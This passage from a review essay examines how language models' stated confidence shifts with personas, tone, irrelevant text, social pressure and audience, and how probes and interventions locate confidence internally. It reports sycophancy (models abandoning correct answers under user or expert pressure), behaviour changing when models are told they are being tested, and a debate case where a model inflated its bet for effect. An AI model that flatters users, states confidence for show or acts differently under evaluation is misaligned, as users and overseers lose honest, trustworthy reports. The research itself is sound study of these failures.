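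The prompts make this weaker evidence of performance than it seems. To collect the answers, Xu and colleagues told the model that it was an expert or a layman. To collect the confidence, they described a third person, "A", as an expert or a layman and asked how many questions A could answer. Real experts do score higher than laymen, so a higher number for A is sensible. The estimates didn't account for the models getting no more questions right when imitating an expert than when imitating a layman, but that error isn't the same as the models claiming more confidence for themselves.

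In the other test, which is closer to performed confidence, the researchers told the model that it had a certain race, gender and age, and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores in every group. They gave lower estimates as women than as men or non-binary people, and as people aged 18–24 or over 55 than as people in between. GPT-4o's estimates hardly varied. The results for race are unclear, because the paper's introduction describes the Asian persona as the most confident, but its conclusion lists that persona among the underconfident ones.

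A persona's age is irrelevant to a physics question, and the models' answers barely changed with the persona. Only their confidence estimates changed, whereas a model fully role-playing a less able character would also answer worse.

Personality has similar effects. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) assigned traits to models judging relevance and found that high neuroticism reduced overconfidence in every model except DeepSeek-V3. High conscientiousness made the models assert their confidence more strongly, but did less to reduce overconfidence.

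Changing the identity mentioned in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy, so researchers have to check accuracy each time. *Calibrated?* (2026) added mentions of sexual orientation and religion to medical questions, and most models then answered less accurately. One biomedical model's accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points when questions mentioned both homosexuality and Catholicism. The study measured confidence by how closely sampled answers agreed in meaning, so it doesn't show how confident the models would have said they were.

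### Asking for confidence without an answer

To reduce overconfidence, Xu and colleagues ask for the confidence estimate in one prompt and the answers in another. They compared this with a quiz-style prompt that asks for both at once.

The separation alone can greatly change the stated confidence. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o expected to get 69.4% right under the quiz-style prompt and 51.1% when it gave no answers. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 38.9% and 37.8%. On college biology, the estimate was 97.1% in both cases. The largest change came on 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA, a hard test. When GPT-4o gave its confidence along with each answer, it averaged 87% confidence and got 31% right. With the remedy, it expected to get 25% right and got 36%.

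Part of this improvement comes from lowering the model's stated confidence, which helps on hard questions but can hurt on easy ones. On college biology, Claude's calibration error rose from 4.2 points with an ordinary confidence prompt to 17.1 with the remedy. Personas also still influenced stated confidence in both of Xu and colleagues' persona tests, which used the remedy.

Xu and colleagues suggest that answering raises a model's confidence because producing the answer dominates the process and leaves the model to fall back on a typical number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer higher when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. This tendency could also explain the increase, since a model that has not yet answered has no answer of its own to overrate.

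That tendency varies widely between models. Presenting an answer as the model's own raised the stated percentage by 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and by 35.4 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. This is the opposite of flattery, which would raise the rating of the user's answer. Besides the stated percentage, the probability the models assigned to the answer being true also rose, by an average of 15.8 points.

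### Criticism, praise and irrelevant text

Zhang and colleagues studied tone as part of a comparison between stated confidence and internal measures. They tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, such as judging grammar or answering multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, and on two tasks with free-form answers. The models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 10. For the classification tasks, the researchers compared this number with the token probability of the chosen option.

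The correlation between stated confidence and token probability averaged 0.135 across individual questions, but it was 0.483 when both measures were averaged over each combination of task, model and prompt. So a model that states higher confidence on a whole task often has higher token probabilities there too, though this is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer. The correlation between averages came from the base models and from the difference between base and instruction-tuned models. Among instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow users' requests, it was practically zero.

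Stated confidence was also less well calibrated in instruction-tuned models, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287, compared with 0.191 in base models. Its question-by-question correlation with token probabilities was slightly higher, at 0.172 compared with 0.118, though that difference could be chance. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have made stated confidence less accurate without weakening its correlation with token probabilities.

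For free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with how much the meaning varied across five sampled answers. In the instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia questions and reached at most 0.25 on questions about a passage of text. Internal measures like this one may not be a fair standard for judging stated confidence, but the weak correlations show that stated confidence doesn't simply reproduce this measure.

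To test tone, the researchers put a short remark before the prompt. Some remarks were critical ("Your last answer was full of mistakes"), some were approving ("You are a genius"), and some were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. In another version, they told the model to make its confidence reflect its token probabilities.

| Addition to the prompt | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
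|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to reflect token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

The changes were statistically significant for all three kinds of remark, but not for the instruction.

Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks all raised the models' stated confidence, although criticism should have lowered it if the models were trying to please the user. Compared with the irrelevant remarks, praise raised confidence by 0.15 points more on the ten-point scale, and criticism raised it by 0.04 points less. These differences are in the directions one would expect from models trying to please, but they are tiny, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether they could be due to chance. Most of the effect seems to come from having any extra text in the prompt.

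The choice of models also makes flattery a less likely explanation. The test used Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B. Going by the paper's model list, these are base versions. Base models aren't trained on human approval, so such training can't have taught them to flatter. But they do tend to continue patterns in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues gave base models two worked examples, each with a confidence score, a very high score in an example pushed the models' own scores towards 8–10. A stray remark before the examples could easily shift the scores too.

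The paper gives no accuracy figures for the test of tone, so the remarks may have changed the answers as well as the confidence.

#### How much variation is normal?

These remarks shift stated confidence by 2 to 4 percentage points. For comparison, a model's number also varies when nothing changes. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) had models rate the same answers repeatedly. For Claude, the standard deviation of the ratings for a question averaged 2.1 points on one general test and 12.7 points on a harder science test.

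When stated confidence on a hard question varies randomly with a standard deviation of 12.7 points, nobody could detect a shift of 3 points on that question alone. For an average over 200 questions, the standard deviation falls to about 12.7 / √200 = 0.9 points, so a shift of 3 points would stand out. Tone can therefore have a real average effect that is too small to notice in any one conversation.

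Rewording the request for confidence can also change the confidence a model states. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept the answer fixed and varied the confidence prompt among equivalent wordings. The scores changed enough to alter decisions that depend on a threshold, such as accepting every answer above 80%. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three formats for expressing confidence and required a correlation of at least 0.60 between them as a sign of a stable underlying quantity. It concluded that stated confidence varies too much with the format to count as a stable quantity. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), larger models gave steadier confidence across prompts, so results from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters may overstate the problem for the largest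 models.

To show that the audience affects a model's stated confidence, an experiment therefore has to find a larger difference between prompts than an equally long neutral remark or a simple rewording would produce.

### The same reasoning with unrelated text around it

Irrelevant text can raise a model's confidence even when its reasoning is held fixed. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) took Qwen3-32B's written reasoning for 500 mathematics problems, cut off the last 64 tokens, and asked the model how confident it was in its partial solution. They kept the reasoning the same but varied what came before the problem: nothing, a passage of Shakespeare, or an earlier exchange about an unrelated problem.

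The model nearly always chose one of the two highest ratings available, so the researchers reported how often it chose the very highest. These are the results for reasoning that the model had originally written with nothing before the problem:

| Material rated | Nothing before the problem | 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | Earlier exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete reasoning, rated in words | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
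| Nearly complete reasoning, rated from 0 to 99 | 85.9% | 88.4% | 90.4% | 88.8% |
| First half of the reasoning | 38.0% | 50.3% | 57.8% | 48.6% |

A passage from Shakespeare gives no sign of what answer anyone believes or wants. When Rodionov and colleagues read the model's reasoning after such passages, they found that it mentioned the text only briefly, to dismiss it as irrelevant. This is the clearest evidence that a model's confidence can rise without any social cue.

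The model may not be performing its higher confidence, however, because its behaviour also changed. In a related test, the researchers let the model continue the shortened reasoning for another 64 tokens. With nothing before the problem, it finished within those 64 tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare before the problem, it finished 46% of the time and used words that often introduce a second check, such as "wait" and "but", less than half as often. A model that states higher confidence and checks less may really have become more confident, at least in the sense that matters to the decision view. If so, it stated its confidence sincerely, even though its credence had risen for a bad reason.

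The extra confidence wasn't justified, because models generally did worse when they solved whole problems after a long irrelevant passage. On olympiad mathematics, for example, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B fell from 74.5% to 67.8%.

These results complicate studies of how audience affects stated confidence, because telling a model that its reader is a professor means adding text to the prompt. Adding only 128 tokens, less than a typical paragraph, raised the share of top ratings by 6 points for nearly complete reasoning and by 12 points for half-finished reasoning. If an experimenter compares a prompt that describes a professor with one that describes no reader, some of the difference may come from the extra length rather than the professor. Adding a neutral passage of the same length to the second prompt would separate the two effects.

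### Scores near the maximum

The first two rows of the table describe the same reasoning in the same settings, but the long passage raised the share of top ratings by 28 percentage points on one scale and by less than 5 on the other. On the scale from 0 to 99, the model typically chose 98 or 99. If it had used only those two numbers, its average would have risen from 98.86 to 98.90, and a study reporting only averages would have found no effect.

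Models' stated confidence commonly bunches around a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, on questions covering general knowledge, arithmetic and popular misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 68.4% of the time, although only 79% of those answers were right. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Reasoning models in particular rarely give mid-range probabilities, according to research that *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews.

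Scores are capped at 100, so an average can hide part of an admiring user's effect. Suppose such a user would add 10 points to each of Gemini's scores if the scale had room. The 68.4% of scores already at 100 can't rise, so the average rises by at most 0.316 × 10 = 3.2 points. A harsh critic who takes 10 points off every score lowers the average by the full 10. An experimenter who looked only at averages would conclude that the model responds much more strongly to critics than to admirers, when it responds equally to both.

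Bunching also weakens correlations, because identical scores can't reflect differences between questions. Zhang and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter base model of Qwen3 varied its stated confidence much less than its Qwen2.5 predecessor, with a standard deviation of 0.71 against 1.23 on the ten-point scale. The correlation between stated confidence and token probability fell from 0.340 in Qwen2.5 to 0.218 in Qwen3. Bunching could also explain part of the result for tone. If remarks pushed scores towards the top of the scale, the scores would have had less room to vary, and that alone would have lowered the correlation.

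A different scale helps a little. Dai and Wang measured how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, using a ratio where 1 means as well as its performance on the task would allow. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised this ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a range of 60–100, the scores still clustered near the top. Harder material may help more. The half-finished reasoning in Rodionov and colleagues' test left more room for the ratings to rise. Whatever the scale, a study of framing should report how often the model gave its highest score as well as the average.

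Bunched scores can still separate right answers from wrong ones. In Dai and Wang's tests, stated confidence did so with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88. A model can rank its answers fairly well using only three numbers, but those numbers are poorly suited to detecting small changes of tone.

### Expert listeners, high stakes and announced tests

There appears to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that records the probability a model states while changing just one of these: the listener's expertise, the stakes, or whether the model is told it is being evaluated. The invented example of an admiring user and a harsh critic has therefore not been tested directly in published research on current models. The closest studies either measure something else or change several things at once.

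Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same tasks worded as a test and as ordinary use. The test wording made the model reason at greater length, often by hundreds of characters, but did not consistently improve its accuracy. In a separate comparison, the model hedged more and made fewer confident errors when prompts praised caution, and it gave shorter, riskier answers when they praised competence. This suggests that a model's caution changes with the behavior a prompt praises. But the study counted hedges and confident errors instead of asking the model for a probability, and praise for caution also improved accuracy slightly when the model reasoned at length.

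There is even less evidence on how stakes affect stated confidence. *SteerConf* (2025) raises and lowers stated confidence with five prompts, from very cautious to very confident. According to the wording in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), the cautious and confident prompts all begin by saying that the model is making important decisions, so they differ only in their instructions. The most cautious prompt tells the model to give low confidence on almost every answer. A model's compliance with that prompt reveals little about how it would state its confidence to a listener who gave no such instruction.

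A 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, summarised in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), varied both the situation and the user's mood. Models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A model could leave out the explanation without changing its estimate, so this result doesn't show that the estimates changed.

The models' age also limits these findings. The three models in the main persona tests date from the first half of 2024, and the three in the test of tone are small models from the same year. GPT-4o's estimates already varied less across demographic personas than those of Llama and Claude, so newer models may be steadier, but nobody has shown that they are. A direct test would need few resources. Researchers could ask a current model the same hard questions in separate conversations, introduce the reader as an expert,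 a novice or nobody in particular in passages of equal length, and compare the answers and the full spread of confidence scores.

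## Whether social pressure changes the model's estimate or only its answer

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished *normative* influence, where people conform to win approval, from *informational* influence, where they conform because others may know better. A juror who votes with the majority to avoid a quarrel still disagrees with it, but one who does so because the others noticed something she missed has changed her mind. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) therefore links normative influence to being watched by others, and informational influence to *private acceptance*, a change in what the person believes.

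Normative influence would change a language model's report but not its credence, while informational influence would change the credence. A changed answer doesn't show which happened. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the user replies "I think it's Sydney", and the model switches to Sydney. The model may now believe the user, or it may be humouring them. Its stated confidence may not help either, since a model that is humouring the user could say it is 90% sure of Sydney.

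Informational influence can also be excessive, as when a model gives too much weight to a user's unsupported opinion. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by varying who makes a claim and who sees the answer, and by measuring how sure the model was beforehand.

### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on academic multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly on its own. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had rated most plausible. They kept the wrong option the same but varied its source, which could be the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool that the model called itself.

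Models followed every type of source at least some of the time, but they followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the professor's option. If they were mainly trying to please the user, they would have mostly switched to the user's. The user had more influence than a third party without credentials, such as a friend. This could be a small sign of deference, but it may also be reasonable to give a first-hand opinion more weight than hearsay.

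The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record. The stated accuracies were 20%, 50% and 90%. To see how much difference these should make, suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested option 5%. The odds are 18 to 1 in favour of its own answer. If a source is right with probability p and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong options, its endorsement multiplies the odds of the suggested option by

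p / ((1 − p) / 9) = 9p / (1 − p)

This factor is 2.25 for a source that is right 20% of the time, 9 for one that is right half the time and 81 for one that is right 90% of the time. The odds in favour of the model's own answer start at 18 to 1. They fall to 8 to 1 with the first source and 2 to 1 with the second. With the third, they become 4.5 to 1 against the model's answer, so only that source should change it. The models' behaviour changed in the right direction, but Shapira and colleagues don't claim that it changed by the right amount.

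### Hiding the answer from the user

Shapira and colleagues tested for normative influence more directly by keeping the user's false claim and varying who would see the answer. In one condition, they told the models that the user would see the reply and might respond. In the other, they told them that only an independent grader would see it and that the user could never find out what it said. The user's claim shifted the models towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both conditions.

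The models might have ignored the information about the audience, so the researchers checked that they understood it. They asked the models who would receive the reply and what would determine the score. They also added a second decision in which the best choice depended on the audience. In one version, an option called RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points in either case. A model trying to maximise its points should choose RELAY when the user can see the reply and SAFE when only the grader can. In other versions SAFE was always better, so the researchers could detect a model that chose RELAY whenever the user was present. They report that the models understood who the audience was and used this information when it mattered.

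However, the prompts in both conditions stated that only factual correctness counted. The RELAY prompt added that the user's approval would never affect the model's score, training or reward. This removes much of the motive for normative influence. The experiment shows that being seen by the user makes little difference once a model has been told that approval doesn't matter. Ordinary conversations contain no such assurance, so a harder test would tell the model that the user will rate its reply.

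The study also recorded only answers, so its finding about audiences doesn't show whether models adjust their stated confidence for the people they are talking to.

### Models that resist everyone

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. In half of the cases, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct, so adopting it was not always a mistake. Part of the reason Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 is that it also rejected correct suggestions.

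Some models may be less likely to change their first answers no matter who disagrees, which could explain this difference between models. But Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern within single models. When they added instructions not to defer to the user, the models deferred to the user less, but they also followed credible sources less. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models).

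They then looked for a shared cause inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using 512 examples in which a model gave way to a user, they estimated how much each of its weights contributed to this behaviour. They excluded weights that mattered for ordinary answers and set 1,000 of the remaining billions to zero. The models became less sycophantic, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, with little change in general performance. They also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake. As a control, the researchers removed random weights of similar size.

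The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. The two behaviours therefore depend partly on the same weights.

This result makes it unlikely that models have an entirely separate mechanism for pleasing users, but it doesn't show that giving way to pressure changes a model's estimate. The shared weights could either revise the estimate or copy a claim from the prompt into the answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reviews some evidence for copying. That research traced sycophancy to a model's late layers, which overrode a correct answer the model had already represented internally. If that earlier representation counts as the model's estimate, the pressure changed the answer but not the estimate.

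### How sure the model was beforehand

People who are unsure have more reason to rely on others, so informational influence should be stronger when a model is uncertain. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this with six open models and GPT-5.4. They asked each question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and measured how much the answers varied using *entropy*:

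H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of samples that give answer a. If a model answers A 70 times, B 20 times and C 10 times, then

H = 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.16 bits

Entropy is zero when all the answers are the same and 2 bits when they are spread evenly over four options.

In the main test, each model chose from four options. The researchers then asked it to choose between its original answer and a fifth option, which was always wrong. The table shows how often the models switched.

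| Questions | Average of seven models, zero entropy | Average of seven models, entropy above zero | GPT-5.4, zero entropy | GPT-5.4, entropy above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

The largest difference was for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, which switched answers on 7.0% of questions with zero entropy and 77.2% of those with nonzero entropy. Olmo 3.1 32B barely changed on two of the four sets.

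Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and compare it to normative influence. They compare the additional switching under uncertainty to informational influence. The second comparison is reasonable, but the first is doubtful because the prompt in the main test only asked the model to consider the new option. Nobody endorsed it, so the model had no opinion to defer to. The option was also missing from the list when the model first chose, so the model may have switched because it was comparing that option with the others for the first time.

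The increase in switching when someone endorses the option is a better estimate of the effect of social pressure. In a separate test on economics questions, the prompt attributed the suggestion to the user or to a panel of senior economists. Attributing it to the panel made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B switch more, even at zero entropy. It affected GPT-5.4 only when the model was uncertain, which looks more like informational influence.

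#### Do identical answers show certainty?

A limited number of samples can miss an alternative answer. If a model gives another answer 3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that 100 samples will all miss it (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 50 samples, there is about the same chance of missing an answer the model gives 6% of the time.

A bigger problem is that a model can give the same answer repeatedly without being certain of it in other ways. Qwen 2.5 32B switched on 48.9% of the diagnosis questions for which all its samples had agreed. We wouldn't call a doctor certain if she dropped half of her diagnoses when asked to consider another one. On the decision view, the model's readiness to switch is evidence of uncertainty that repeated sampling missed. Some of what Guo and colleagues count as pure sycophancy may therefore be informational influence on a model that was less sure than its consistent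 answers suggested.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) finds signs of normative influence when uncertainty is high. Models received private evidence and equally strong opposing evidence from other people. They more often chose the option their private evidence supported in a medical task with moderate uncertainty, but more often went with the other people in a more uncertain legal task. The legal result could be normative influence, but a model that overestimated how much the others knew would behave the same way.

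### Advice from another model

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models' changes of mind with what the evidence justified. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and University College London, mainly studied Gemma 3 12B. They asked it which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then gave it advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. They had invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They measured Gemma's confidence using the token probabilities of the two options, adjusted to match how often Gemma was right.

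The experiment also varied whether the model saw its first answer or "xx" in its place. Hiding the answer made the model much more likely to change it. Across all types of advice, the model changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden and 13.1% when they were visible. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%.

Seeing its own answer also raised the model's confidence when the adviser gave no answer. Its confidence was then about 21 percentage points too high, whereas it was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden. The model no longer tended to stick with a visible answer when the researchers said it came from a different model. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models rate an answer higher when it appears as their own.

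The model also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

In this example, Bayes' rule requires the model's confidence to fall by 17 points. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer and the advice disagreed with that answer, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required, on average. Here that would be a fall of about 43 points, from 80% to 37%, and the model would change its answer. When the advice agreed with the first answer, Gemma's confidence moved by about the right amount.

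Gemma even responded to advice that was no better than a coin toss. When an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question disagreed, Gemma gave up most of the hidden answers in which it had less than about 77% confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain these results, because it should exaggerate agreement as well as disagreement. The advice also came from another model rather than from the user, the more obvious target for sycophancy. A better explanation is that the model treated the advice as evidence but weighted it badly, although the researchers suggest that training on human approval may have contributed to the overreaction.

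In ordinary conversations a model can see its own earlier answer, so both errors affect its confidence at once. When the advice disagreed with Gemma's first answer, its final confidence in that answer was about 9 points too high if the answer was visible and 30 points too low if it was hidden. A model's confidence after an objection may therefore look reasonable because the two errors partly cancel out, rather than because the model judged carefully.

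### Claims with no speaker

If models conform to please someone, removing that person should remove most of the effect. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested this on six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read a short inserted text and answered again. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
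|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines endorsing a wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same endorsement from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same endorsement from named peers in conversation | 66.8% |
| The same endorsement from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained without a speaker. Adding ordinary people didn't increase it, but adding a panel of experts increased it by 12.9 points. The researchers also had two models answer freely instead of choosing from answer options. In that test, the effect without a speaker was 75.4%, and adding the experts increased it by only 2.1 points.

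A model might assume that an unattributed claim comes from the user, so to make this less likely, Hu and Qu put the wrong answer inside other kinds of text. The models abandoned 80.4% of correct answers when the wrong answer appeared in a retrieved reference, 74.8% when it appeared on an unknown webpage and 67.7% when it appeared in a corrupted log file. Hu and Qu conclude that models treat the inserted answer as evidence, so most of the effect is informational.

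Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so reading an answer might make a model more likely to repeat it, whether or not it treats the text as evidence. Deutsch and Gerard had no need to consider this third possibility for people. In a separate test, two models abandoned 52.0% of their correct answers even when the repeated claim was labelled as an unrelated random string. They abandoned 97.0% when the claim had no label, so the label mattered, but a random string should not have changed any answers. Simple copying can't fully explain the results either, because paraphrasing the claim made almost no difference and endorsing an option that didn't exist had little effect.

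Two other studies also suggest that the content of a claim matters more than the social pressure behind it. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated a user's disagreement from the alternative answer they proposed, and found that for short factual answers, the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models and found that the type of pressure explained almost none of the variation in how often they gave way. The models gave way more often on puzzles when refuting the user's answer took more clues, and they almost always held firm on well-established facts. A model that gives way mainly when it can't easily check a claim seems to be responding to its own uncertainty.

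### Token probabilities under pressure

When Hu and Qu's models abandoned a correct answer, they gave the new wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, although the option they were pushed towards had started at 0.06. These are token probabilities measured when the model answers, so they measure how likely the model is to give an answer, which may differ from what it believes. A model determined to humour the user would also give the user's option a probability near 1. The changes in Gemma's confidence in Kumaran and colleagues' study have the same limitation.

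Token probabilities are more informative when the model's answer stays the same, because they can show a loss of confidence that the answer doesn't. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni added false claims by supposed experts to 1,302 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 followed 80% of the claims. On average, its probability for the correct option fell by 0.51 and its probability for the claimed option rose by 0.69. GPT-4.1 followed only 10%, and its probabilities changed by just 0.01 and 0.02. GPT-4.1 therefore doesn't seem to have lost much confidence when it kept its answers.

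Newer models also resisted most of these claims, with GPT-5 following 4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 following 11%. The later Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions in Shapira and colleagues' comparison. This doesn't show that it is more sycophantic, because Shapira and colleagues chose tempting wrong options and also included correct suggestions, while Çelebi and colleagues chose wrong options at random.

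### Private and public confidence

Only one of these experiments compared models' private and public statements of confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy questions over three rounds. After each speech, a model bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning and explained the bet in a private note. In some debates each model faced a copy of itself, so its chance of winning should have been about 50%.

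Private bets averaged 64.1 after the opening speeches and 75.2 after the closing ones. Bets the opponent could see averaged 63.5 and 74.2. Taken at face value, this is good evidence that the models weren't exaggerating their confidence because the opponent could see it, since they were just as overconfident in private.

Prasad and Nguyen say that the models in the public debates were told only that their opponent was an identical copy. But the prompt in their appendix also tells the models that they have exactly a 50% chance of winning. If the public debates used that prompt, they should be compared with a separate set of private debates that included the same statement. Bets in those private debates averaged 50.0 at the start and 57.1 at the end, so making the bets public would have raised them by 13.5 and 17.1 points. The models may therefore have exaggerated their confidence in public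 a good deal or hardly at all, depending on which prompt they received.

Prasad and Nguyen also compared the bets with the private notes, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. They report the most mismatches when bets were public, but this is true only of notes that contained a number. Among those, 20.4% of public bets didn't match the note, compared with 17.6% of private ones. That is a difference of roughly four bets, since there were at most 360 public bets and about 43% of their notes contained a number. Across all the notes, about 86% of bets matched, whether public or private. These results give no clear sign that an audience increased the mismatches.

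In a few of the notes, a model chooses its number for effect. One model called the debate very close, then decided to bet more than 50 "to show how confident I am". Another planned to bet the maximum because its copy would also bet high and the winnings would be larger. This second model chose its bet strategically, so the bet is weak evidence of how likely it thought it was to win. The paper gives these two notes as illustrations, so they show that such reasoning occurs but not how common it is.

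### What a decisive experiment would record

None of these studies combines a probability stated to the user, a private report and an internal measure under the same pressure. With all three, researchers could tell apart several explanations that look the same from the answer alone. Suppose a user objects to a correct answer without giving a reason:

| Confidence stated to the user | Private report | Internal measure | Likely explanation |
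|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model performed for the user |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The model's credence fell |
| Falls | Falls | Unchanged | The model has a habit of giving way, whoever is listening |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls | The model's statements leave out a real loss of confidence |

Researchers can get a private report from a model more easily than from a person. They can copy the conversation when the user objects, then have the user ask for the model's confidence in one copy and an independent grader ask in the other, so that neither reply can influence the other. But telling the model that only a grader will see its reply also frames the question, and on the role-play view it may cue a different character. Agreement between the two reports would be more convincing if it held across several descriptions of who will see the private reply.

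The internal measure would have to come from something other than the answer's tokens, for the same reason that limits Hu and Qu's figures. One candidate is a probe trained on conversations without social pressure, though its estimate may not count as the model's credence.

The experiment would also need to vary the incentive to please the user independently of the evidence. In some conversations the user would rate the reply, and in others only correctness would count. The same claim would come from the user, from a source with a stated record of accuracy, or from no named speaker. Other conversations would replace the claim with neutral text of the same length, because tone and irrelevant text can shift stated confidence even when no one suggests a rival answer. For sources with a stated record, the researchers could calculate how far the model's confidence ought to fall and check whether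 it fell further.

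## Whether the stated number comes from an internal estimate

A model can say "90% sure" because it has assessed its answer or because it is repeating a stock figure, so the text alone doesn't show where the number came from. With open models, researchers can record the activations that lead up to the number, then change them and see whether the number changes. The readout view and the self-evaluation view are both based on such experiments.

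### Probes and interventions

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, and training finds the weights w and the constant b. In their study of how models compute verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma 3 27B's activations on 3,000 trivia questions and the confidence the model stated in each answer. They fitted the weights that best predicted that confidence, with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training questions. They tested each probe on questions left out of its training. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in stated confidence that the probe's predictions account for.

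A high R² shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. At several tokens, Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence from the activations, but changing those activations had no effect on the model's output. A probe may also detect a simple feature of the question. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, probes on early layers predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, but in 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well.

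To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations:

| Method | What researchers do | What it shows if the output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add a vector to the activations at one token and layer | This direction can influence the output |
| Patching | Damage part of the input, then restore the original activations in one place | That place holds enough information to bring back some of the behaviour |
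| Ablation | Replace the activations in one place with an average over many questions | The model normally relies on that place |

Any large enough change can disrupt a model, so researchers repeat each intervention at a neighbouring token for comparison. An ablation may have no effect because the model still has the same information elsewhere.

### An assessment stored after the answer

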